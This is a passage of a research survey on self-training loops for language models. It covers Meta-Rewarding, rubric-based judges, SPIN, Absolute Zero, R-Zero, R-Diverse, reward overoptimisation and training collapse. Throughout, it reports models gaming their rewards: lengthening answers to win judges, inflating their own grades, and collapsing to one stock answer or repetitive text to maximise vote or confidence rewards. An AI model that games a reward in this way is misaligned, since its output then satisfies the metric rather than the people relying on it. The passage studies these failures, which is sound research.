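In the original loop, the judge improves only as a by-product. Wu and colleagues' method, Meta-Rewarding, trains it directly by having the model compare its own gradings. For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times. The loop picks the answer whose grades vary most and has the model compare every pair of that answer's gradings, in both orders, to decide which is more accurate. These verdicts give each grading a rating, like the Elo ratings of chess players. The highest- and lowest-rated gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

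Meta-Rewarding controls length when it selects a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. If the best answer has a grade of 4.8 and the worst 3.8, a setting of 0.4 counts answers graded 4.4 to 4.8 as equally good and those graded 3.8 to 4.2 as equally bad. The method then picks the shortest answer in the top group as the preferred one and the longest in the bottom group as the rejected one.

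After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, with answers only about 100 characters longer than at the start. Self-rewarding with length control but no judge training reached 35.5%. About 2.5 points of each gain came from fine-tuning on grading examples before the loop began.

That initial fine-tuning also caused most of the drop in the self-rewarding model's second-turn score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The score fell from 7.91 to 7.75 before the first round of self-training, then to 7.68 by the end. The Meta-Rewarding model ended at 7.84.

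The results for the judge were less encouraging. When comparing two gradings with different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. Its average grade for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from mediocre ones. It also became more likely to favour whichever grading came first (68%, up from 44%), despite the precautions against this. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

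The model's agreement with human rankings, excluding ties, was 64.6% before the loop, peaked at 68.3% after the second round and fell back to 64.8% after the fourth. An earlier version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that the gain faded because the model's answers had drifted from the human-written ones in the test. It also reports that the model preferred longer gradings, just as it had preferred longer answers, so the researchers had to filter the gradings as well.

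### Rubrics

Another way to improve a judge is to give it better instructions. In preliminary tests, Yuan and colleagues compared their point-by-point grading instructions with a version that had the model choose among five described levels of quality. With the same model, agreement with human rankings was 65.1% for point-by-point grading and 26.6% for choosing a level.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judges, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two dedicated reward models, on 150 examples, 50 for each of three biases. It measured how often each judge picked the right answer with and without a rubric (a written list of criteria). The averages over the nine judges are below, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

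| Bias | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% (24–62%) | 75% (66–82%) |
| Formatting | 42% (28–52%) | 70% (50–82%) |
| Tone | 51% (48–62%) | 78% (66–94%) |

Without a rubric, the judges performed at about chance level, and somewhat worse on formatting. The rubric helped every judge on every bias. With only 50 examples per bias, differences of a few points between judges mean little, but an average gain of more than 25 points is too large and consistent to be noise.

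Even with a rubric, the judges were wrong about a quarter of the time on these examples, and a self-training loop would reinforce those errors in every round. Yu and colleagues tested only the judging and didn't train a model on the improved verdicts. Yuan and colleagues' judge already had a general rubric, and its answers still more than doubled in length.

### The third-round drop

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested whether the gains continue. They started from two models already trained with DPO and compared two ways of self-grading. One used a judge prompt like Yuan and colleagues'. The other used the "implicit reward", β · log [ P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ], which scores an answer by how much the previous round of DPO raised its probability. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

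| Model and reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, judge prompt | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
| Llama-3-8B, implicit reward | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Zephyr-7B, judge prompt | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Zephyr-7B, implicit reward | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |

All four runs scored lower in the third round than in the second, and Llama-3 with the judge prompt ended below its starting score. Its raw win rate still rose from 15.50% to 19.78% over the three rounds, so someone looking only at that measure would have concluded that the training had helped.

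Length probably isn't the whole explanation. The implicit reward strongly favored longer answers, with winners averaging 1,031 characters more than losers, so Chen and colleagues added a penalty to remove the bias. They found that the judge prompt needed no penalty, because its winners and losers were already about as balanced in length as a penalty could make them. Even so, the raw win rate in the Llama-3 run went from below the length-controlled rate to above it, which suggests that the answers got longer.

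Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop. Wu and colleagues drew a new sample of 5,000 prompts for each of four rounds, and their model's length-controlled win rate rose in every round. This fits the explanation, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

Repeated preference training can also do harm without self-grading. As a control, Chen and colleagues continued DPO on a fixed set of existing preference pairs. Zephyr scored 13.40% after the first round and 4.96% after the second, far below its starting score, while Llama-3 rose from 20.22% to 21.04%. A drop in later rounds is therefore not enough to show that self-grading caused it.

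### A theory of why self-rewarding can work

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why the loop can improve a model. It replaces the five-point grade with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability the current model assigns to its own answer, so more probable answers get higher rewards.

With β = 1, an ideal update squares every probability and rescales. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After one round they are 78%, 20% and 2%, and after two rounds the first answer has 94%. If the first answer is right, the model has become more reliable. If it is wrong, the model is now almost certain of a mistake. (Rewards based on a majority vote among the model's answers carry a similar risk.)

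The main theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n pairs each, this share is, with high probability, at most about

1 / (γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is: it is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite answer. The minimum confidence c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its favourite answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the favourite and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are above zero, that β is small, and that the class of models under study contains the ideal result of the update.

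Fu and colleagues emphasise the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with T. They conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, whereas a single round can fail if that model's predictions are too uncertain. But c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term can't be larger than the first. Extra rounds can therefore reduce the expression in brackets by half at most, which weakens their conclusion.

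The bound is also very loose for answers of ordinary length. If the favourite answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer's probability is about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small, the bound stays above 100% until n passes a billion pairs, unless γ is large, and Yuan and colleagues used a few thousand pairs.

The theory explains how a model can become more consistent without outside information, and why its gains would slow down. It doesn't cover the main side effect of the real loop, because it treats all answers as equally long. In practice each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, so this reward would tend to favour short answers, whereas Llama 2's answers got longer.

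## Letting the model write its own problems

A model learns little from problems it always solves, so a self-training loop with a fixed set of problems eventually runs short of useful ones. Several research groups have borrowed the idea of self-play from board games, where programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against themselves. For language models, the term refers to two different methods. One uses a fixed set of prompts and trains the model to prefer human answers to its own answers from the previous round. This training should stop changing the model once its answers match the human ones. The other method has the model write new problems and then learn to solve them, and it has no such stopping point.

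### SPIN: preferring human answers

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced the first method, SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested DPO's implicit reward.) SPIN starts from a model already given ordinary fine-tuning on prompts with good answers. In each round, the latest model answers the same prompts again. The dataset's answer is always the winner of the preference pair and the model's own answer is the loser, so the loop needs no judge. The model is then trained with the DPO loss, using the previous round's model as P_ref.

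If the model gives each answer the same probability as the dataset does, winners and losers look alike and there is nothing left to learn. Chen and colleagues prove that training comes to rest at this point and, for a suitable β, nowhere else. An ideal round gives

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) · [ P_data(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ]^(1/β).

Suppose the dataset's answers to a prompt are split 60% to 40% between two forms, and the model's are split 90% to 10%. With β = 2, successive rounds move the model's 90% to 79%, 70% and 65%, approaching 60%. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop reaches 60%. If β is below 0.5, each ideal round overshoots the target and leaves the model farther from it, in log-odds, than before. Chen and colleagues mostly used 0.1, and their runs were stable presumably because each round stopped well short of the ideal update.

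Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The "human" answers used in training came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds, with gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Shrinking gains fit the theory, but they would have shrunk anyway because the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β to 5 in the last.

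Most of the improvement was in school maths (26.8 to 39.0) and truthfulness (43.7 to 54.9). Scores fell slightly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (60.9 to 60.0), and on Winogrande, a commonsense test (74.2 to 73.7). One more pass of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the MMLU score more than SPIN did, to 57.9, though it raised the Winogrande score. The small loss of knowledge under SPIN is therefore not evidence that repeated rounds do special damage.

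### Absolute Zero: problems that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no human-written problems or answers. One model alternates between the roles of proposer and solver, and a Python interpreter serves as the checker. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output, one of which is hidden and must be supplied by the solver. For example, the program might reverse a word and drop the first letter of the result, so that "stone" becomes "nots".

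- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it. "Stone" is correct here, and so is "stony", because Python runs the program on whatever input the solver gives.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Python tests it on pairs the solver hasn't seen.

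To propose a deduction or abduction problem, the model reads a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different, then writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The first example it sees is a program that returns its input.

Python then runs each proposed program. The loop discards programs that crash, return nothing, use a banned package or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, Python's output becomes part of the answer key, so the key is correct even when the model's own reasoning is poor.

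The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

Success rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 therefore give rewards of 0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver gets right only once. It is the small number of attempts that favours moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight attempts and each has probability p of success, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8. This peaks at about 0.65 when p is 26%. When p is 2%, the average reward is only 0.13, because usually all eight attempts fail.

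The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Before reinforcement learning updates the shared weights for both roles at once, the loop standardises rewards separately for each of the six combinations of role and problem type, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the solver gets 80% of deduction problems right and 30% of abduction problems, the standardised reward for a correct answer is 0.5 in the first group and 1.5 in the second (ignoring format errors), so successes on the harder type have a stronger effect.

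### Gains in maths from practice with code

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks. The table shows average scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
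| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

Every model improved at maths, although the loop included no maths benchmark problems. All the Qwen models gained more in maths than in coding. Zhao and colleagues compare this with six models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on human-written coding problems, whose maths scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. This comparison overstates the advantage of self-play, since four of the six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0. But the other two, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the 15.2 points from self-play.

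There were few losses on these benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 73.2 to 71.3 on one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, a difference of three problems out of 164. The models also picked up habits that no reward mentioned, such as writing step-by-step plans as comments in their code. Their answers grew longer, most of all on abduction problems, where they tried one input after another. (Tests of refusals and other safety behaviour in these models come later.)

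About four fifths of the gain did not depend on rewarding the proposer. The combined score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method and to 45.4 when only the solver's attempts counted in training. Training on deduction alone gave 43.3, and leaving earlier problems out of the proposer's prompt gave 43.8. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) does not train the proposer at all. A frozen model writes and varies problems, and the solver's results determine which ones to keep. The paper reports reasoning scores competitive with R-Zero, which does train its proposer, in less than half the training time.

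### R-Zero: answers decided by vote

A maths problem written in words doesn't come with a program that produces the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's own majority vote instead. They start with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and train them in turn:

1. The proposer writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2·|a − ½|, where a is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. It loses some of this reward if the question's wording resembles others in the same batch.
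3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the solver to give the most common answer.

The reward is 0.5 when a is 0.25, 1 when a is 0.5 and 0 when a is 1. Here a measures only how often the solver's answers match each other, whereas s in Absolute Zero measures how often they are correct. A confusing question that splits the answers evenly can therefore give the proposer as much reward as a hard one. The answer key can also be based on as few as three matching answers out of ten.

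Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the voted answers from the first three rounds, and ran a separate check with Gemini over four rounds. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, which averaged 42.6 on seven maths benchmarks before training.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted answers correct, by GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | not reported |
| Voted answers correct, by Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
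| Average maths score | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The two checkers give different levels, but both show a steep decline. Part of the cause is that the proposer wrote harder questions, as intended, and the majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions. Judged by GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 59% of first-round questions right but only 47% of third-round ones.

The maths score still rose for three rounds, then dropped. Smaller models peaked earlier. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 16.8 at the start, 27.4 after the first round and 25.2 after the fourth.

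Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers are the main cause of the drop. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its voted answers were correct, while the 4-billion model kept improving until only 49% were. This rules out a single threshold for all models, but wrong answers could still do some of the damage, and small models may tolerate fewer of them. (A later section takes up majority-vote rewards in general.)

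Results were worse when the two roles shared one model's weights. The model's maths score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. According to Gemini, only a third of its voted answers in the third round were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its answers come from Python.

R-Zero also improved general reasoning. Across three tests, Qwen3-4B gained an average of 4.8 points in the paper's main table and 7.5 in its abstract, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.5 in the main table. The filter in step 3 mattered more for general reasoning than for maths, so a developer who tested only maths would have missed most of the harm from bad questions. Without the filter, Qwen3-4B's maths average was 1.7 points lower and its general reasoning average was 4.5 points lower, almost back to where it had started.

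### Harder problems, but not more varied ones

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied how Absolute Zero affects the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter coding models. They collected 800 deduction problems from different stages of training and had the 7-billion model attempt each one eight times, before and after self-play. The model solved problems from later stages less often and wrote longer answers to them, so the proposer had moved on to harder problems.

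The solver's range of answers didn't widen in the same way. Self-play raised pass@k when k was small. The starting model did better when k was large, but that difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of a loss. Entropy, the average of −log P over the tokens a model samples, also fell during training, meaning the model's output became more predictable. It fell more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter model whose proposer role was not trained. Training the proposer added only 1.4 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and that small gain may come with some loss of variety.

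Chae and colleagues also tried R-Zero's target of a 50% success rate. In Absolute Zero, this target hardly affected entropy and lowered final accuracy by about 2%.

Some researchers offer a proof that self-play can't take a model beyond the abilities of its starting point, but their argument only explains why new solutions are slow to emerge and doesn't rule them out over a long run. Training raises or lowers the probability of answers that the model samples, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero can never appear. But language models normally give every possible answer some probability, however small. For very unlikely answers, the proof only limits how much their total probability can grow in one update. If the limit were 20%, that probability could still grow a thousandfold in 38 updates.

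R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but the proposer can still repeat problems in two ways. It can reuse questions from earlier rounds, and it can put the same problem into a new story. For example, one question might give the number of heads and legs in a group of chickens and rabbits and ask how many there are of each, and another might use vehicles and wheels but need the same pair of equations.

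In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) call this a "diversity illusion". For each new R-Zero question, they found the three most similar earlier questions and asked GPT-4o whether the new one was equivalent to any of them. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training, even as the wording penalty fell.

Their remedy is to compare questions by how they are solved rather than how they are worded. A coding model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, and a second model converts the program into a list of numbers for comparison. The proposer loses reward when a question is too close to others in its batch or to any from earlier rounds. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, to protect skills it has already learned.

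With R-Zero, Qwen3-4B's maths average fell from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth, almost exactly where it had been before training. With R-Diverse, it rose in every round and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 when R-Diverse ran without the comparison to earlier rounds and 50.5 when it used the original wording measure, so either half of the remedy alone seems to prevent most of the fall. The scores rose even though R-Diverse still takes its answers from a majority vote, which supports Huang and colleagues' view that wrong answers weren't the main problem, although Li and colleagues don't report how many of the voted answers were right. The remedy is incomplete, since 53% of R-Diverse's questions were still duplicates at the end.

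Self-play can leave gaps in what a program learns, and a well-known example comes from Go. In 2023, a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave reported that their attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play. The attacker won by steering the game toward large ring-shaped groups of stones, which rarely arise in self-play and which KataGo misjudged, although it didn't play Go well in general. Human players learned to beat KataGo the same way. Some of the same researchers later tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of such positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same strategy.

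### When a new round has nothing new to teach

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measure how much new material each round brings. They train a small language model on the problems and solutions from round t − 1, then use it to score the data from both rounds. The score, called the cost, is the average of −log P per token, so unfamiliar text costs more. The "learnable information gain" of round t is

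G = (average cost of round t's data) − (average cost of round t − 1's data).

If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence of the new data from the old plus the change in entropy. Suppose a loop produces two kinds of problem, split evenly in one round and 90% to 10% in the next. The divergence is 0.37 and entropy falls by 0.37, so the gain is zero even though the data have changed, because they have only narrowed. Unfamiliar data raise the gain whether or not they are useful, so a round of gibberish would have a large gain.

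Wang and colleagues ran a basic proposer–solver loop on Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds and tested the model on 500 held-out competition maths problems. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

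Here the target skill collapsed and variety fell. Four other signals, including entropy and two measures of varied wording, fluctuated with no clear warning of the decline. The paper describes the run as following R-Zero, which trains on voted answers, but according to an appendix, the loop checked answers against the true ones. If the appendix is right, training on wrong answers can't explain this decline.

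Wang and colleagues also prove that a loop with no outside signal can't gain information about the skill being trained. Everything in round t + 1 comes from the model in round t plus random noise, and processing information can't add to it. The proof applies to R-Zero's votes but not to Absolute Zero, where Python supplies facts the model may not have known. It also doesn't directly limit accuracy, because a model can contain the information needed to answer a question and still often get it wrong. R-Zero's early gains show that this kind of improvement can be substantial.

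But a reliable checker wasn't enough to keep a loop improving. Over 15 rounds, accuracy rose, levelled off and declined in STaR, SPIN, Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse, as well as in the basic loop. R-Diverse, which had improved steadily over five rounds, may therefore have only delayed the decline. In all six runs, the gain per round fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule, and came within a point of the best model from each run. The peak can come much later with other tasks and models, as it did for STaR in Koh and colleagues' CommonsenseQA runs.

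## How the choice of reward decides whether training collapses

The reward strongly affects how long a self-training loop keeps improving the skill it targets, but performance can later decline even when the reward is accurate. Any of the four common kinds of reward can rise without the model becoming more skilled.

| Reward | What can raise it without raising the skill |
|---|---|
| Exact checker | Right answers from faulty reasoning, code that passes weak tests, or merely following the required answer format |
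| Learned reward model | Features that went with quality in the reward model's training data, such as length |
| The model's majority answer | Agreement on a wrong answer, or one stock answer to every problem |
| The model's own confidence | Very short or repetitive text, or certainty about a wrong answer |

### Overoptimising a reward model

The classic measurements come from training on human feedback. To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by this model. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

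With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β the strength of the later decline. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20, drops to 1.09 at 81 and returns to zero at 148. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the curve is d · (α − βd). Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

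Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn to score longer answers higher, for example, and keep doing so well past the point where length helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality 1 point above average. The score exaggerates the gain, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

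A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

Gao and colleagues also calculated how repeated rounds should affect the gold score if each round uses fresh human ratings and a new proxy. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the score. In the example above, four rounds covering a total distance of 9 would end at 6.08 instead of 1.09. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and they didn't test it. A self-training loop that keeps the same reward model, as ReST did, gets none of this benefit.

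The same curve fits DPO-style methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as the gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied that amount without finding an explicit law for it.

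### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can improve by judging its own answers only if its judgments contain information that its answers don't. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap, which is the average quality of the answers after the model filters or reweights them by its own judgments, minus the average before.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 67% of the accepted answers are correct, 17 points more than in the full set. If the next model reproduces the accepted answers and the judge repeats its verdicts, accuracy can't improve further, because the only wrong answers left are ones the judge accepts.

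Real gaps were smaller. On GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, Qwen-1.5 7B answered 53% of questions correctly, and keeping only the answers it marked correct after written reasoning raised accuracy by 4 points. The judging method mattered a lot. When Qwen-1.5 14B rated answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", keeping the top-rated ones lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for all the Qwen-2 models, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B started at 9% accuracy and gained 17 points, but smaller versions gained nothing.

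On GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues then changed only the judge. With true labels, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k did not fall over the rounds. When the judge was Qwen-1.5 72B, which is stronger than the model being trained but still makes mistakes, pass@k fell again for large k.

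They attribute this to wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time and gives one particular plausible wrong answer 30% of the time. The judge accepts that wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, and rejects all others. The right answer's share falls to 1.8% after one round of training and 0.2% after two. Pass@64 falls from 96% to 69% and then to 12%.

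This result comes from one model on one benchmark, so it shows that judging errors can cause a loss of variety but doesn't show that true labels always prevent one. Other experiments find such losses even with a sound reward. Song and colleagues also caution that some first-round gains had nothing to do with judging. For the two smaller models, accuracy rose by more than the gap because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

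### Majority votes and stock answers

A majority vote can supply the reward without a judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one. At its peak, the trained model scored about twice as high as the starting model on competition problems outside the training set. On two of three training sets, the peak score matched what the same method achieved using true answers instead of the majority vote.

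On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training with true answers kept improving the model over the same period. When accuracy collapsed, the voting reward and the KL divergence both jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random tokens and then give the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum voting reward because all 32 answers agree.

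*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026; RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) analyses the early phase mathematically. An ideal update follows the rule given earlier for DPO. It multiplies the majority answer's probability by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, three updates raise a majority answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The paper concludes that training converges on the starting model's majority answer, right or wrong, and calls this sharpening. Real updates move only part of the way towards the ideal update. The theorem's stated assumptions are that the majority answer never changes and that its probability always rises, but these would also allow the probability to level off below 100%.

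Sharpening explains the early gains better than the collapse. Suppose a model's single answers are right 45% of the time and its majority answers on 60% of problems. Complete sharpening would raise pass@1 to 60% and leave it there. For accuracy to fall towards zero, the majority answers must change, but the theorem assumes they don't. The stock answers that Shafayat and colleagues found are such a change.

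The most informative remedy was to take the votes once, from the starting model, and keep those labels fixed. Training became much more stable, and performance was about as good. Some of the fixed labels were wrong, so wrong labels alone don't cause the collapse. The danger comes from labels that change as the model changes. With fixed labels, a model that gives the same answer to every problem gets almost no reward.

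An experiment by He and colleagues supports this. They picked 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority votes were wrong, yet training on those votes still improved accuracy on two sets of competition problems. This fits the doubts of R-Zero's developers, described earlier, that wrong votes caused their model's later decline. It also shows that a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that the labels taught the model anything. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that gains can also come from meaningless rewards or from test problems that leaked into a model's earlier training. It adds that researchers haven't settled when training without labels works.

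### Rewards for confidence

Rewarding a model's confidence removes even the need to compare final answers. The simplest version rewards an answer's total probability, which favours short answers, as noted earlier. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes that bias but favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and adding more of it can raise the average. For example, if an answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 900 repetitive tokens at −0.01 raises the average to about −0.06.

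He and colleagues saw both failures when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO. Rewarding total probability led to very short answers, and two rewards based on entropy led to repetition. Training degraded more slowly when the reward was a majority vote or self-certainty, which favors token probabilities that are far from uniform. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem, but nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. A run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

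The number of training problems mattered more. Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, sets of 32 or 128 problems didn't lead to collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. Three repeat runs at 32 and at 512 gave the same result. With 32 problems, the model's answers to each problem soon agree, so further training changes it little. Its KL divergence from the starting model was about half that with 512. Shafayat and colleagues saw similar stability when they trained on a test set of 30 problems. They also delayed collapse on DAPO by using only its easiest third, and avoided it by stopping when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set.

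The starting model matters too. Under the same majority-vote training, fewer than 1% of the rewards for Llama-3.1-8B were correct by step 40, while the share stayed above 80% throughout for a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained on reasoning examples. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on true answers. He et al. therefore suggest choosing a model for further training by first doing a short run without labels, which takes little compute.

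Self-grading can work better when answers are easy to check. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only arithmetic. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models marked their own solutions. The marks became less accurate around step 200, as the model found wrong solutions that it marked as correct, but their accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising. The paper groups this method with "external" rewards, such as running a program. That grouping is generous, because the marks still come from the model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

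### A collapse despite an exact checker

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin reports that training collapsed even with an exact checker, which avoids the problems of flawed judges and labels that change during training. Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote Python solutions to competitive programming problems, and each solution received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward.

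The 200-step collapse described at the start, a rise from 25% to 81% followed by a fall to near zero, came from a single run of the 7-billion-parameter model. Lin's main experiments chain ten rounds of 20 steps each and repeat the chain with different random seeds. The table shows average pass@1 at the end of the tenth round, with 95% intervals.

| Model and method | Final pass@1 | Interval | Seeds |
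|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| 7B, REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| 7B, REINFORCE with control between rounds | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| 7B, group-relative rewards | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| 7B, group-relative rewards with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |
| 3B, REINFORCE | 4.9% | 2.1–9.5% | 5 |
| 3B, REINFORCE with control between rounds | 9.5% | 6.3–12.7% | 5 |

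The early-stopping rule passes on the model saved at the step where a round's score peaked. It limits the next round to three more steps than it took to reach that peak, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 20. Control between rounds compares a round's final score with its peak and may shorten or reject the next round's plan. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this control raised the final score in four of five seeds, by 4.6 points on average, with an interval from 0.4 to 8.9. On the same model, early stopping reached 8.2% and group-relative rewards reached 6.8%.

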